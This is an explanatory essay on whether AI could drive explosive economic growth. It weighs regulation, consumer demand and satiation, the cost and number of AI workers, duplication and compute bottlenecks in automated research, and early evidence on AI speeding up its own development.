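Restrictions would have to last for decades to prevent explosive growth this century. Current proposals are far more limited. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed rules for leading developers. They include outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. About 120 waits of 90 days would add up to 30 years. A government could impose longer delays by blocking training, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

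### Demand

Customers may still want people to do some jobs after AI can do them better. Computers have long beaten the best human chess players, yet people pay to watch humans compete, and they may also prefer human teachers or therapists. These preferences increase f, just as tasks that AI cannot do would. Erdil and Besiroglu think such preferences cover 5–10% of current tasks and set σ between products at 0.7, which allows output to rise by a factor of roughly 2,000 to 20,000. Nordhaus's test on consumer spending implies a similar σ of about 0.8.

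The value of f is less certain. Hammond notes that machines can already pour coffee, but customers in rich cities still pay baristas to do it. People may choose more human service as they grow richer, so the share of today's jobs that depend on such preferences could understate f. With f at 25% and σ at 1/3, output would still rise eightfold. After that, the number of people available would limit growth again, so a lasting preference for human work would allow a burst of explosive growth but not a permanent acceleration.

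Satiation is a separate objection, because it would apply even if customers did not care who made a product. Hammond argues that human wants are finite. A day has only 24 hours, and a collector with hundreds of cars cannot drive them all. Richer people increasingly spend money on status, which one person gains only at another's expense. Erdil and Besiroglu assume in their formulas that people always value more consumption, which leaves no room for satiation. They note that AI systems might one day own property and buy things themselves. They also note that military strength or chip production could explode even if GDP did not, but that is a different outcome from the growth in world output they set out to forecast.

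Satiation seems more likely to end explosive growth than to prevent it. Erdil and Besiroglu observe that in most countries, giving everyone the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output many times over. At 30% growth a year, even a tenfold rise would take about nine years. But people need money to buy what they want, and many could lose their wages if AI does their jobs. The owners of AI could spend their income on building more machines, which also counts as output. Hammond argues that production would then outrun consumption and profits would collapse. Governments could prevent this by taxing the owners and redistributing the money, and Jones notes that rich countries already redistribute a great deal.

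## Whether AI copies act like researchers or like capital limited by computing power

Even if governments permit it and customers want the output, explosive growth needs a workforce that can multiply quickly. Those who expect such growth argue that if an AI system can do a researcher's work, each copy of it is another researcher. Kremer's and Jones's models don't require the minds that find ideas to be human. A child needs two decades of care and schooling, but a developer can start another copy of a trained system, with all the original's skills, as soon as a chip is free. Developers can also choose to copy only their best system, while a human workforce includes people of varying ability.

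Sceptics reply that AI software is cheap to copy but expensive to run. If an AI worker is a running system that does one person's work, the number of AI workers equals the available computing power divided by what each one needs. That computing power comes from chips, which cost money, take time to make and are also needed for researchers' experiments. Copies of one system also tend to produce the same ideas, and duplicate ideas add nothing.

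AI raises d towards 1 because AI copies are like capital, so the comparison is not an objection in itself. The dispute is over how fast the number of copies can grow, and whether more copies would produce new ideas or only more of the same goods.

### Growth from more AI workers alone

Erdil and Besiroglu have an argument that needs no new ideas. Technology stays fixed in their model, and output depends on workers, with a weight of 0.7, and on other capital, with a weight of 0.3. If an economy can buy both, its growth rate depends on the share of output it saves (s) and the cost in dollars of adding one AI worker (c). Their condition for growth above 30% amounts to

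growth = 30% × s × (150,000 / c)^0.7

The estimate of c starts from the human brain. Joseph Carlsmith's best guess in 2020 was that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. Hardware that fast would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that cost, an economy that saves 20% of its output, a normal rate in Western history, grows by 30% a year. Carlsmith's higher estimate of 10^16 calculations a second raises the cost to $150,000. Growth is then only 6% a year, and reaching 30% would require saving all output.

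Hardware has become cheaper since 2023. If its price has kept halving every 2.5 years, as Erdil and Besiroglu expected, it has fallen by a factor of about 2.3.

| Brain estimate and year | Cost per AI worker | Growth if the economy saves 20% | Saving rate needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, 2023 | $15,000 | 30% | 20% |
| Best guess, 2026 | $6,500 | 54% | 11% |
| Higher estimate, 2023 | $150,000 | 6% | 100% |
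| Higher estimate, 2026 | $65,000 | 11% | 56% |

At the same pace, the cost under the higher estimate would reach $15,000 in about 2031.

The $15,000 figure is probably too low for c, the one-off price of adding an AI worker. It comes from a $30,000 chip that uses $30,000 of electricity over three years and could run about 1.6 AI workers, so it is roughly what one worker costs per year. On the same figures, c would be about $19,000 for the chip alone or $37,500 with the electricity, which gives growth of 26% or 16%. Chips also wear out. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if capital lost 30% of its value each year, the economy would need a saving rate of 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. They leave out the cost of robots and assume that buying chips on this scale would not raise their price.

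AI companies' prices provide a check that does not depend on the brain. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that GPT-5 could do an hour-long software task for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. At those rates, a 2,000-hour work year would cost $2,000 to $20,000 with GPT-5, so $15,000 a year was a reasonable guess for tasks that AI can do.

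Prices for a fixed level of performance have since fallen much faster than hardware prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that they fell five- to tenfold a year, and Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the fall at 13-fold a year since 2023. But *The Price of Progress* also points out that much of the progress on benchmarks came from using more costly models. A system that could completely replace a worker might therefore be expensive at first and become cheap within a few years.

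### How many AI workers the chips could run

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million AI workers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone could run about 7 million in 2025, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. It divided the text that OpenAI's models could produce in a day, about 19 trillion tokens (short pieces of words), by the amount equivalent to one person's working day. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain gives only about 100,000 workers, so the estimate depends heavily on the method. The 7 million figure covers only tasks that AI can already do.

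A newer estimate from Epoch AI, published in October 2026, starts from the supply of memory chips. Memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading model at once, or billions of copies of more efficient open models. The US labour force is about 165 million people and the world's is about 3.6 billion. With a weight of 0.7 on labour, raising world output by 30% through extra workers alone would take about 1.6 billion workers as productive as the average person. Copies of leading models could not supply that much labour even if they worked around the clock, or four times a person's hours.

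The number of AI agents that can be run is growing quickly, though. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. A few more years at that pace would produce billions of AI workers.

Whether chip production can keep growing at this pace depends on money. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and argues that a further acceleration in chip production would require dramatic economic changes. A trillion dollars is roughly 1% of world output. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, an economy that saves 20% grows fastest if it spends 14% of output on AI workers. So far, chip production has grown because investors moved money into it from elsewhere. For growth this fast to last decades, AI workers would have to produce enough to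 pay for their successors.

### A larger economy or richer people

Erdil and Besiroglu themselves raise the further difficulty that AI workers add to production without adding consumers, at least if statisticians do not count what AI systems consume. If the world's population doubled, output could eventually double without making anyone richer, because the newcomers would make and consume the same things as everybody else. With AI workers, a tenfold rise in consumption would have to give each existing person ten times as much. That may be harder, because people want better products and not just more of the ones they have.

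They see "some kernel of truth" in this and think explosive growth would be significantly harder if AI could not speed up research. They reply that existing technology could still bring most people closer to the living standard of the richest. This kind of growth would use no more land or energy than the same growth in output from a larger population. But at 30% growth a year, the room for catching up would probably run out within a decade or two, and AI workers would then have to invent new technology for growth to continue.

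### Why counting researchers can mislead

Copying a factory and its staff doubles output, but copying a research team may add nothing. Trammell (2026) observes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams could do the same work and produce only one result. Growth models usually include a penalty for duplication, but they still assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion.

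Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI makes a more basic objection in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The standard model treats research effort as the number of researchers adjusted for productivity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In Tadepalli's example, the model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

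His alternative divides AI research into tasks. Humans can do all of them and AI can do some, and because σ between tasks is below 1, each one can become a bottleneck. He asks when this produces a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up through its own feedback with no growth in computing hardware or human researchers. AI must improve fast enough in two ways:

- **Efficiency** is the amount of research work that AI gets from each chip on tasks it can already do. It takes the place of population growth, because the number of chips is fixed. Without it, automating more tasks only spreads the same computing power more thinly.
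- **Capability** is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Without progress here, the tasks left to humans eventually hold everything back, as Jones and Tonetti's weak links do in the wider economy.

Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading labs about 2.4-fold. In logarithms, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives a return of 1.07. Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just over the required factor of 2.

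For capability, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of task that AI has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software rather than more computing power. He infers from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs humans. With σ at 0.61, the capability return is 3.45.

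Both estimates of the returns exceed 1, but their 95% intervals are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only capability in 37%, only efficiency in 7% and neither in 7%. He warns that the 49% is not a probability, because it depends on ranges he chose to span uncertain evidence. Estimates of efficiency growth alone range from 0.09 to 1.17 in the same logarithmic units, which would put the efficiency return between 0.1 and 1.4.

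The objection about students is strong when AI can do only part of a researcher's job. It is weaker against Erdil and Besiroglu's main case, in which AI can do every task, because a copy of a system as good as Radford would be another Radford. The objection also partly applies to Tadepalli's model, because he still lets a large quantity of lower-quality work substitute for better work within a single task.

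Duplication remains a problem even if every copy is brilliant. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, notes that copies of one model share the same biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Some research steps also have to be done in sequence. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make a change and test it before they know what to try next. If methods for dividing up and combining research improve too slowly, automation could raise the growth rate once but not keep it rising indefinitely.

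Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people because they can share code and results instantly and need no years of training. Developers could eventually make them more varied than a human team, and a more intelligent system could speed up research without any increase in numbers. Some models assume that better software only lets more AI researchers run on the same chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, says these models describe a "labour explosion" and may understate what is possible, because AI could also use its research to become more intelligent.

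### Whether research would run short of computing power

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Whether a shortage of it would stop an acceleration depends on how easily more thinking can replace more experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this by looking at how much OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek increased computing power per employee as it became cheaper relative to wages, using data from 2014 to 2024.

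Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from two versions of their model. In the simpler version, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing power and research labour is 2.58, so the two are good substitutes and an acceleration is possible. The other version counts experiments close to the size of the newest models, which needed more computing power as models grew. Its estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An acceleration would then require ideas to get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

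The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, which is a serious weakness in the second estimate.

Even with σ below 1, software progress could speed up greatly before computing power limited it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a standard formula with σ at about 0.83. In that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. This limit is very sensitive to σ. If labour and computing power have equal weights, which reproduces the 30-fold figure, a σ of 0.5 allows only a doubling.

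Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* takes the sceptical view further. It argues that AI copies would use chips that could otherwise run experiments, so a lab should run no copies unless their ideas were better than those of its best people. This argument goes too far because it assumes that labs already have more good ideas than they can test and that AI helps only by supplying ideas. In practice, labs are giving AI more of their chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

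### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the feedback is strong enough yet. They measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Leading models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so research productivity would have to rise about sevenfold a year to meet that threshold.

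The actual gain appears to be smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would be 4% per point.

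The 15% threshold is uncertain too. It is based on the assumption that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. One estimate they list is a cut to a tenth, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they found. They also expect that the gain per point is rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, even though AI wrote most of the lab's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab attributed an unusually strong new model to more computing power and organisational investment, which fits the view that chips are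 the limit. But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report deserves more weight because it includes measurements, but AI could have become more useful since the period it covers.

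### From AI research to the wider economy

AI research could accelerate without the rest of the economy doing so. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that most work requires. Software can automatically check whether an algorithm is faster, so AI can practise on such problems and improve quickly. If broad abilities depend on data that is hard to collect, they could improve much more slowly. Epoch AI's tests in November 2026 suggest such a gap. None of six recent models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees on its own work tasks.

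In science more widely, AI also seems to help with some stages of research more than others. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. These are the scientists' own impressions, and discovery could still speed up despite a longer backlog if researchers test the most promising ideas first. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

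When a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, thousands of AI copies can try different approaches, and failed attempts use only computing time. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks, as the Lean and Mathlib communities describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In medicine, researchers still have to give a new drug to patients and wait, so more AI researchers would help mainly by choosing better drugs to test.
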